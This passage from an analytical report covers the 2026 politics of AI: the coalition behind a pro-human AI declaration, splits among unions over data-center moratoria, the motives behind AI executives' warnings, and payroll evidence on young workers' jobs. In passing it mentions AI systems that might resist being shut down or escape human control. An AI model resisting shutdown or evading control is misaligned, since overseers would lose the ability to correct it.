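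Three weeks before Sanders's bill, a broader coalition published a statement of principles. According to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), the statement has 34 principles, and its supporters include Steve Bannon, progressives, labor unions and faith groups. More than 40 organizations had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter #70*. Particle News' *Broad coalition unveils ProHuman AI Declaration* lists individual signatories including Yoshua Bengio, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and Daron Acemoglu, the economist who measured how many jobs robots had taken. It also reports that the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders helped draft the text.

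The preamble, reprinted in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, describes a "race to replace" people, first as creators, counselors and companions, and then "in most jobs and decision-making roles." Power would collect in "unaccountable institutions and their machines." This is close to the idea of gradual disempowerment, and a teacher worried about her job and a researcher worried about human control can both sign it sincerely.

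The principles themselves separate superintelligence from work more clearly. The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* covers superintelligence under its first heading, "Keeping Humans in Charge," in a clause titled "No Superintelligence Race." Work comes under other headings. The section on concentrated power calls for AI's benefits to be shared broadly, and the section on human agency favors AI that empowers people instead of replacing them. Nobody could enforce these principles in a workplace, whereas Sanders's staff had asked for specific changes to union elections, overtime and unemployment insurance.

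Signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles. This makes it easier for Bannon and a teachers' union to both sign, but it makes a signature poor evidence that someone supports every clause. A union may have signed because of the passages on work and have no view on superintelligence.

Alongside the text, the organizers published a poll, the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), in which more than eight in ten of 1,004 likely voters supported human oversight of AI. The pollsters offered pairs of opposing statements, one supporting the coalition's view, and people rarely choose less human oversight when they give up nothing by choosing more.

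### Populists on the right

Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, has backed this declaration and the 2025 statement against superintelligence. He has also joined Sanders in opposing data centers, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley has gone further in Congress, with separate bills on testing AI for loss of control and on reporting layoffs. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* describes him and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, as increasingly critical of AI, while the Trump administration has mostly left AI companies alone.

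These Republicans are unusual among right-wing populists, who mostly stressed AI's opportunities in the parliaments that Chueri and Törnberg studied. Bannon holds no office, so a study of parliamentary speeches would not include him. America's populists may also have an easier target, since most of the leading AI companies are American and their owners are famous.

Sanders has tried to reach the same voters. On the day his staff published their report, he wrote a Fox News opinion piece about it, according to his office's *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*. Trump's supporters would also recognize Fain's comparison with the trade agreement, because Trump had attacked the agreement for years. Teamsters leader Sean O'Brien links the two camps, having supported Sanders before growing closer to Trump. He wants the federal government to require a human safety driver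 in robotaxis.

Left and right can cooperate on stopping a data center because they only have to agree to oppose it, but they would find it harder to agree on when construction should resume. Sanders's staff accused Trump of gutting labor protections and proposed a large expansion of union power, while Hawley's two bills would leave that power unchanged. Under the moratorium bill, building could restart only after Congress passes new laws on workers' share of the gains, so a coalition that agreed on the halt but not on those laws could end up prolonging the halt indefinitely.

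### Unions that build data centers and unions that fear replacement

The AFL-CIO, whose 65 member unions represent nearly 15 million workers, discussed AI at length at its national convention in June 2026. In its resolution, the federation told politicians they could stand with "Big Tech's drive to maximize profits at all cost" or with working people, but not both. Speakers attacked software that monitors staff, digital copies of performers and biased algorithms. They concentrated on how employers already use AI, as the British unions had before the Bletchley summit.

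The resolution supports "responsible and careful technological change," which is far less than a halt. The federation's president, Liz Shuler, stood beside Sanders in April while he called for a moratorium. In June she said that AI needed guardrails but that a moratorium was the wrong way to get them, according to Truthout (2026). National Nurses United, the American Association of University Professors and the flight attendants' union back Sanders's bill. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers has asked its members to write to Congress and post on social media against any ban on data center construction.

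Some construction unions depend on data centers for much of their work. In *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* (Levy, 2026), a union spokesman estimates that data centers provide at least half of the hours worked by the electricians' local in metropolitan Washington. The estimate for building trades in central Ohio is at least 40%. After four years without recruiting any apprentices, a boilermakers' local in southwestern Pennsylvania assembled a class of more than 200, partly because data centers need new power plants.

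Union figures may exaggerate organized labor's share of the work. The plumbers' and pipefitters' union says it has members on over 90% of American data center projects. A contractors' association thinks only about a third of the labor is unionized, as in commercial construction generally. Both could be right, since the first figure includes projects with only a few union pipefitters.

These unions have become some of the industry's most effective allies. Levy reports that they opposed a statewide moratorium in Maine, which the governor later vetoed, and an Illinois proposal to make data centers supply their own energy. At some town meetings, only union representatives speak in favor of a project. Katie Muth, a Democratic state senator in Pennsylvania, has struggled to win her colleagues' support for regulating data centers because the unions back a weaker bill.

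Mark McManus, the president of the plumbers' union, argues that refusing to build data centers would achieve nothing because companies would get them built anyway. He is probably right about a boycott by one union, but his argument doesn't apply to a federal law that stops everyone from building them. Sanders's adviser Faiz Shakir replied to the building trades that a short burst of good construction jobs is not worth the loss of many permanent jobs elsewhere. That may be true for workers as a whole, but the gains and losses usually fall on different people, such as electricians and customer service workers respectively.

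The union split is therefore mainly an economic dispute between people who have jobs because of AI now and people whom it may replace later, and it would exist even if nobody worried about extinction.

### Borrowed words

Unions have adopted some of the language of catastrophe. In an AFL-CIO press release reprinted in the Maritime Trades Department's *Federation*, labor leaders warn of "the existential risks that AI poses to workers," such as lost jobs and threats to their safety. Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026) gives Shuler's reasons as safety, privacy and job security. Ocasio-Cortez spoke of "the existential harm AI poses to our society" after complaining about surveillance, deepfakes and electricity bills. In a single statement, Sanders used "catastrophic" for job losses and "cataclysmic" for loss of control.

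Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, said at the April press conference that a human being must be "in charge of society, not a robot, and not a chatbot," according to AFT. She was talking about who makes decisions on AI, and about a White House event where the first lady had appeared with a humanoid robot. Tegmark might have used the same sentence two weeks later about a machine that resists being shut down. Counting words like "existential" in union speeches would greatly overstate the concern about extinction.

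Safety protests can also be misrepresented as protests about jobs. In March 2026 a group called Stop the AI Race held a protest about superintelligence outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Transformer describes an AI-generated picture of the event that showed a dense crowd around a woman in front of a "SAVE OUR JOBS" banner. The real protest drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men, with signs such as "IT'S SMART ENOUGH."

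### Where the alliance strains

A moratorium would put some people out of work immediately. Sanders told the Senate that four companies would spend about $670 billion on data centers in 2026, which is roughly 2% of American GDP. GDP would fall by less than that, because the companies buy many of their chips abroad and could spend some of the money on other things. But a sudden fall of even half that size could push a weak economy into recession. People who think AI has a one in five chance of killing everyone would accept a recession to prevent it, but a union leader whose members have mortgages could reasonably want a higher chance that the sacrifice is necessary, or want someone else to bear the cost.

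The allies also want different things from controllable AI. Proof that people could control superintelligence would remove the safety campaigners' main objection but not the unions', because a controllable system could still replace union members.

Many unions want to bargain over AI rather than stop it. Sanders's staff praise contracts that protect port workers from automation and an agreement that commits the video game company ZeniMax to using AI that assists its testers. Fain wants a 32-hour week, which some AI enthusiasts expect. The United Electrical Workers' *AI for Public Good, Not Private Profit* (2026) calls for public and worker control of AI so that it can shorten the working day without cutting pay. These plans depend on useful AI. They also assume that whoever owns a system can control it, which safety campaigners reject.

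Some unions also take the industry's money. In 2025 the American Federation of Teachers announced a training center with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Trevor Griffey, an officer of one of its California locals, told Truthout that the national union has since done too much to help teachers adapt to AI and too little to organize them. Weingarten still spoke at Sanders's event, and her union helped write the declaration, but the funding gives the union a reason to prefer rules to a halt.

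A permanent ban on superintelligence could serve both sides better than its supporters have advertised. Tegmark told the April panel that superintelligence, by definition, far outperforms humans "at every job." The September bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), sets a lower bar. According to its summary, it covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Such a system could do most office work, so the ban would protect many white-collar jobs, though the announcement never mentions them.

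The definition may be too broad to last. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence. If regulators agreed, the ban could cover a product that people were already using at work, and employers would join the building trades in opposing it. A narrower definition would be easier to pass, but it would allow controllable AI that could still replace call center workers.

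### The midterm elections

The November 2026 midterms were a poor test of whether voters prefer candidates who talk about jobs or about extinction. Few voters had ranked AI among their top issues. Most favored stricter guardrails, but that could mean a kill switch, a limit on automated firing or both. A candidate who attacked both AI companies and high electricity bills could have won because of the electricity issue alone.

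Campaign spending also makes election results harder to interpret. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees backed by investors and AI executives, had reported raising more than $75 million by the spring and claimed to have raised $140 million. If a critic of AI lost to a candidate with that support, voters might have rejected the critic's message or heard less of it. Researchers could learn more by comparing candidates in similar districts who opposed planned data centers because of jobs, safety or utility bills.

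Union leaders were already thinking about the next presidential race. At the June convention, Massachusetts AFL-CIO president Chrissy Lynch dismissed Gavin Newsom's executive order on AI as "just more research" when workers needed action. She also opposed the moratorium and said that companies could build data centers responsibly. A Democrat who wants the whole labor movement's support in 2028 will have to win over both the nurses, who want a halt to construction, and the electricians, who want more of it.

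## Warnings from AI companies and what the job data show

Some of the best-known warnings about unemployment and extinction come from people who sell AI. In May 2025, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. In September 2026, amid warnings of catastrophe, he urged the leading American AI companies to slow down together. Companies rarely warn that their own products could do such serious harm, so critics have looked for a commercial motive.

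### What a company might gain

AI companies' warnings can also advertise their products. An employer who hears that a program could soon do half the junior work in an office may want to buy it. In an essay republished by Asia Times, the economics writer Noah Smith suggests that talk of replacing people may appeal to corporate customers and investors who want to stop paying for labor. Warnings of extinction advertise less directly, by implying that the product is extremely powerful. Critics call this "criti-hype," meaning criticism that repeats the seller's own exaggerations. Bristow and colleagues note that people still disagree about whether companies benefit from attention to extinction.

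Warnings about AI can also lead to rules that rivals cannot afford to meet. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Senate that the government should license the most powerful AI models. A large company can easily pay for the lawyers and testers that a license requires, while a start-up might not be able to. But OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 the following year, which is hard to explain if it wanted expensive rules to keep rivals out. Anthropic's support for the lighter SB 53 fits that motive better, because Anthropic already published safety plans of the kind the law requires, but it is equally consistent with Anthropic thinking the law was a good idea.

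Finally, a warning can make a choice seem inevitable. If AI will take people's jobs whatever anyone does, there is little point in blaming the company that builds it. Smith thinks Anthropic sincerely believes that progress is inevitable and is therefore telling society to strengthen its welfare state, which he considers reasonable for anyone who shares that belief. But he thinks most people see AI as something society can choose not to build, so to them Amodei is making a threat. Amodei's call for a slowdown is hard to reconcile with this version of the theory, since it told people they did have a choice.

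### Older views and real costs

Altman had both worries before he helped found OpenAI in December 2015. In 2014, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, he warned of "a new idle class" and considered a universal basic income as a remedy. Early in 2015 he made the statement about the greatest threat to humanity that Senator Blumenthal later took to be about jobs. Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on how AI systems can cause accidents, at Google in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. The paper is weaker evidence that his worries predate his company, because it doesn't predict extinction or mass unemployment.

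These dates make it unlikely that either man invented the dangers to sell a product, but they are weaker evidence of why each man talks about the dangers now. Someone can believe a warning and still consider sales in deciding when to repeat it and to whom.

The warnings have probably reduced public support for the industry. Smith thinks voters reacted badly to its pitch, which he summarized as a promise to put people and their descendants on welfare forever and perhaps wipe out the species. Warnings about jobs also give governments a reason to take the companies' money. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Smith quotes, says that "some kind of nationalization becomes potentially imperative" if AI displaces much of the workforce and a few companies run most of the economy.

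Amodei has proposed measures that would cost Anthropic money. In the interview with Axios, he suggested that governments take perhaps 3% of what AI companies earn when people use their models and redistribute it. In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he supported progressive taxes and warned that AI could concentrate wealth more than in the Gilded Age, the era of industrialists such as John D. Rockefeller. These proposals are some evidence that he is sincere, since a cynical executive could more easily have proposed nothing, although proposing a tax carries little risk if he expects nobody to pass it.

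One weakness in the argument from lost support is that voters are not Anthropic's main customers. Smith reports that Anthropic recently overtook OpenAI in revenue and valuation, though he notes that such comparisons are uncertain for privately held companies. If he is right, Amodei's warnings may have damaged the industry politically without reducing his own company's sales.

### The 2026 change of tone

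In the spring of 2026, several technology leaders began telling the public to worry less about their jobs. Altman said the purpose of AI was not to take people's jobs, and said executives who predict it will take jobs are "tone-deaf." Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, harshly criticized AI executives who call their technology a job-killer. The investor Marc Andreessen attacked the idea that AI would cause job losses.

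Huang had always predicted that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed, and he now said so more loudly. Altman's view changed gradually. In 2021 he wrote that the price of many kinds of labor would "fall toward zero." By 2024 he had "no fear that we'll run out of things to do," and in 2025 he expected people to find new jobs that might look very unlike today's. OpenAI's mission statement still described its goal as building "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work," but the company had begun to mention that goal less often. It used the term "artificial general intelligence" 12 times in its 2018 statement of principles and twice in its 2026 statement.

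The optimists offered two main arguments. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, expects demand for work to rise as the work gets cheaper. If AI makes code cheap, companies will write far more software, which will create more security problems and more work for security staff. The economist Alex Imas expects that even once AI can do most tasks better than people, jobs will last in what he calls the relational sector, where customers pay for a human being, as they do with therapists, nurses and live performers. Smith is skeptical because he has seen passengers pay extra for a driverless Waymo to avoid a human driver.

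### Evidence or unpopularity?

The job data did not improve shortly before the change of tone, as they should have if new evidence had caused it. The best-known American measure of harm to young workers got worse between mid-2025 and mid-2026, though employment as a whole held up in both years. Levie's argument wasn't new either, since economists have long pointed out that cheaper production can increase demand.

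Public opinion fits the timing better. Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll had just recorded a sharp rise in the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities. Smith thinks it made sense for AI leaders to reassure people then, especially when both parties might compete to punish the industry. He also suspects Altman saw a chance to present OpenAI as the human-friendly alternative to Anthropic.

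But AI's unpopularity can't fully explain the change in executives' warnings. Altman's forecasts had softened by 2024, when, according to Gallup, attitudes toward AI were improving. The main change in 2026 was that he criticized other executives for saying what he had once said himself. Amodei, whose warnings were the loudest, did not change course. If he had been warning people only to win their favor, he would probably have stopped when they turned against AI.

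The self-interest theory therefore fits some people better than others. It explains the sudden increase in reassurance in 2026 fairly well. It applies to Amodei only if frightening the public still helps him with customers, investors or regulators. That is possible, but critics would need to show it, for example by comparing what he tells investors with what he tells voters.

The change also separated the warning about job losses from the warning about losing control of AI. An executive can say that AI will create plenty of work and still warn that it might escape control. A company that uses fear to sell its products might drop whichever warning hurts sales, so critics should assess its motive for each one separately.

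### Layoffs blamed on AI

A company that cuts staff may prefer to tell investors that it has automated the work, rather than that it hired too many people or is losing customers. Amazon's chief executive told staff in June 2025 that AI would shrink the company's corporate workforce. According to The Globe and Mail, Amazon later admitted that its cuts reversed excessive hiring during the pandemic. The newspaper also cites a study that attributed fewer than 5% of a year's American layoffs to AI, and Harvard data showing that layoffs were rising whether or not firms were adopting AI.

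Employers have been much more reluctant to name AI on official forms than in public announcements, as New York's layoff notices showed. Announcing an AI strategy may impress investors, but an employer gains nothing by naming AI in a layoff notice and might attract regulators. Because these incentives differ so much, neither the announcements nor the notices are reliable on their own.

Some layoffs probably are due to AI. In France, DG Trésor, the government's economic policy department, says that the first redundancies attributable to AI have been mainly in finance and information technology. But few firms seem to have gained enough from AI to replace many people with it. Genre and Parpais (2026) report a Banque de France survey from February to April 2026, in which 67% of French firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI. Only 31% of those users had already seen productivity gains,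 which is about one in five of all the firms:

0.67 × 0.31 ≈ 0.21

A firm can still dismiss people because it expects gains from AI later. It can also stop hiring, which layoff notices don't record. Layoff counts could therefore exaggerate AI's role in dismissals while missing most of its effect on employment.

### Young workers in American payrolls

The most detailed evidence on hiring comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, a sample of 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to AI, and compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups with workers of the same age in the other three.

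Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment fell by about 11% among the more exposed young workers and grew by about 10% among the less exposed. If the first group had kept pace with the second, its employment would also have grown by 10%. Its actual level was lower by:

1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.19

This gap is the 19% that headlines report, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Total employment in the age group fell by only about 2%, and employment across all ages in the sample grew by about 6%. The gap also doesn't equal the share of jobs that AI removed. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and becomes an electrician widens it twice, by lowering employment in one group and raising it in the other.

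Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared young workers with older ones in the same occupations and found no similar gap among the older workers. A general slump in those occupations is therefore an unlikely explanation. The comparison can't rule out causes that mainly affect beginners, such as a general slowdown in hiring, poor schooling during the pandemic or the difficulty of training people who work from home.

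The divergence seems to come from hiring. The rate at which young workers left or lost exposed jobs fell at least as much as in the least exposed jobs, while a gap in hiring opened after 2022. The researchers found a similar divergence in occupations that don't require a degree and among people aged 18 to 21. This counts against the explanation that a general hiring freeze hurt exposed young workers more because many of them finish a degree at about 22 and then look for their first job.

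The result is less certain when the comparison accounts for education. The table shows how much less employment grew for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Each row holds a different characteristic of the occupations constant.

| Held constant | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points | 19.3 points |
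| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Working from home | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Interest rates and remote work explain little of the gap, but controlling for education cuts it by at least half. With all three held constant, the 8-point estimate has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so the true gap could be zero. The smaller estimates are better if graduates are struggling for some reason other than AI. But if AI is good at the kind of written knowledge universities teach, holding education constant removes part of AI's own effect. The payroll records can't settle which explanation is right.

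Timing is another difficulty. Exposed occupations grew unusually fast early in the pandemic, then fell back before ChatGPT was released. By late 2022 they had returned to about their earlier position relative to other occupations, and the decline continued for more than three years. Neither AI nor a return to normal can therefore explain the whole fall from the pandemic peak. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, reports that other researchers have found similar effects in the United States and Britain "beginning in 2022." Since ChatGPT was released at the end of November that year, any decline earlier in 2022 must have had another cause.

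ADP's customer sample also has too many large firms and too many exposed occupations to represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew by 13.2 points in ADP's records but by only 2.2 points in a national survey, and the survey estimate's margin of error includes zero. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the researchers' results, traces the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to revised survey weights.

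The strongest reason to suspect AI is the kind of work affected. Employment of young people fell most in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to Anthropic's model Claude, but did not follow the same pattern where they use it for help. The link weakened steadily with workers' age. Interest rates would not obviously explain these differences. Anthropic supplies the data on how people use Claude, which is a concern for anyone who suspects AI companies of advertising their power, but the main result also holds with several measures that don't come from Anthropic.

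### White-collar jobs below the old trend

The Burning Glass Institute, a labor research group, and the nonprofit RAISE US used a simpler comparison in November 2026. They estimated how many white-collar jobs the United States would have if growth had continued as it did from 2005 to 2019. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate of about 33.4 million, compared with an actual 31.9 million. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

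The comparison is between actual employment and what it would have been if the old trend had continued. AI is only one of the things that disturbed that trend. The researchers also name higher interest rates and the reversal of pandemic hiring. Reversing a hiring spree would normally return employment to the trend without taking it 1.5 million below, so it explains the fall since 2023 better than it explains the whole gap. Higher interest rates or slower growth in the working-age population could have pushed employment below the trend.

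Job advertisements give somewhat better evidence because they can be compared across industries. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021. In the broader economy, the share had hardly changed. But the average includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, when industries that now use AI heavily may have hired more beginners than usual.

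The Burning Glass Institute subtitles the report "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers," which is more definite about the cause than those cautions justify. RAISE US also has partners with a stake in the subject. In *AI is plowing through the workplace*, Boak (2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among them and says the group started with more than $500 million for education and training. Its co-founder, Gina Raimondo, warns of unemployment high enough to "destabilize our country and our democracy." A group that trains displaced workers has reason to expect many of them, and its partners may welcome claims that AI is powerful. These interests are a reason to examine the trend line, which anyone can do with public employment figures.

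### France and Canada

In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France, French researchers Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. The researchers also found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

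These results are compatible because fewer employees were also leaving their jobs. When fewer people leave, a firm needs fewer recruits to stay the same size. That could have reduced hiring without AI, though it doesn't by itself explain why hiring fell more in exposed occupations. In the comparison between firms, growth could conceal jobs that AI replaced, because successful firms may be more likely to adopt AI. Some young people may also have received temporary contracts instead of permanent ones.

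The evidence against blaming AI is stronger in Canada. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), a Statistics Canada study, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, both in occupations exposed to AI and in those that were not. Growth was weaker among people aged 15 to 29 than among those aged 30 to 49, and weaker among people without a bachelor's degree, according to Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*. If AI were the cause, graduates would probably have fared worse, since they do more of the exposed work. Mehdi and Frenette could not separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic's aftermath, rapid population changes and trade tensions with the United States.

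A later Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Head Topics reports that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. *The Weakest Link* (Royer and Tapp, 2026) found the weakness concentrated among teenagers, whose unemployment rate had passed 20% by mid-2026. Few teenagers work as programmers or analysts, so something other than AI must be hurting most of them.

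That doesn't rule out a smaller effect of AI on office work. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people in highly exposed occupations have had more trouble finding work since 2019, relative to those in less exposed ones. The rates at which people lost or left their jobs stayed about equal. This resembles the American and French pattern. But the comparison starts three years before ChatGPT's release, so AI may not have caused all of the change.

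### How Amodei's forecast is doing

Amodei's forecast runs until May 2030, so figures from 2026 can only show whether employment is changing fast enough for it to come true. The American gap for young workers grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. If it kept growing by about four points a year, it would reach roughly 35% by mid-2030. That would be a serious loss for people starting their careers, but well short of half of all entry-level office jobs, even if AI caused the entire gap. The forecast would come true only if the change sped up a great deal, which Amodei expects because he thinks AI will improve quickly.

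Anthropic's researchers have not found the effect on unemployment that he predicted. In March 2026 they described the difference in unemployment between exposed and unexposed workers as small and insignificant, according to Digital Applied (2026). They also reported a 14% drop, which they called only marginally significant, in the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 found work in exposed occupations. If Anthropic wanted to advertise its power to replace workers, it could have left the study unpublished.

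Employment figures are a poor guide to Amodei's other warning. If AI replaces few people by 2030 because it is less capable than he expected, that would be a reason to expect a catastrophe later, if at all. But if employers adopt capable AI slowly, or find new work for their staff, the danger of losing control of it could still grow while payrolls stay the same.
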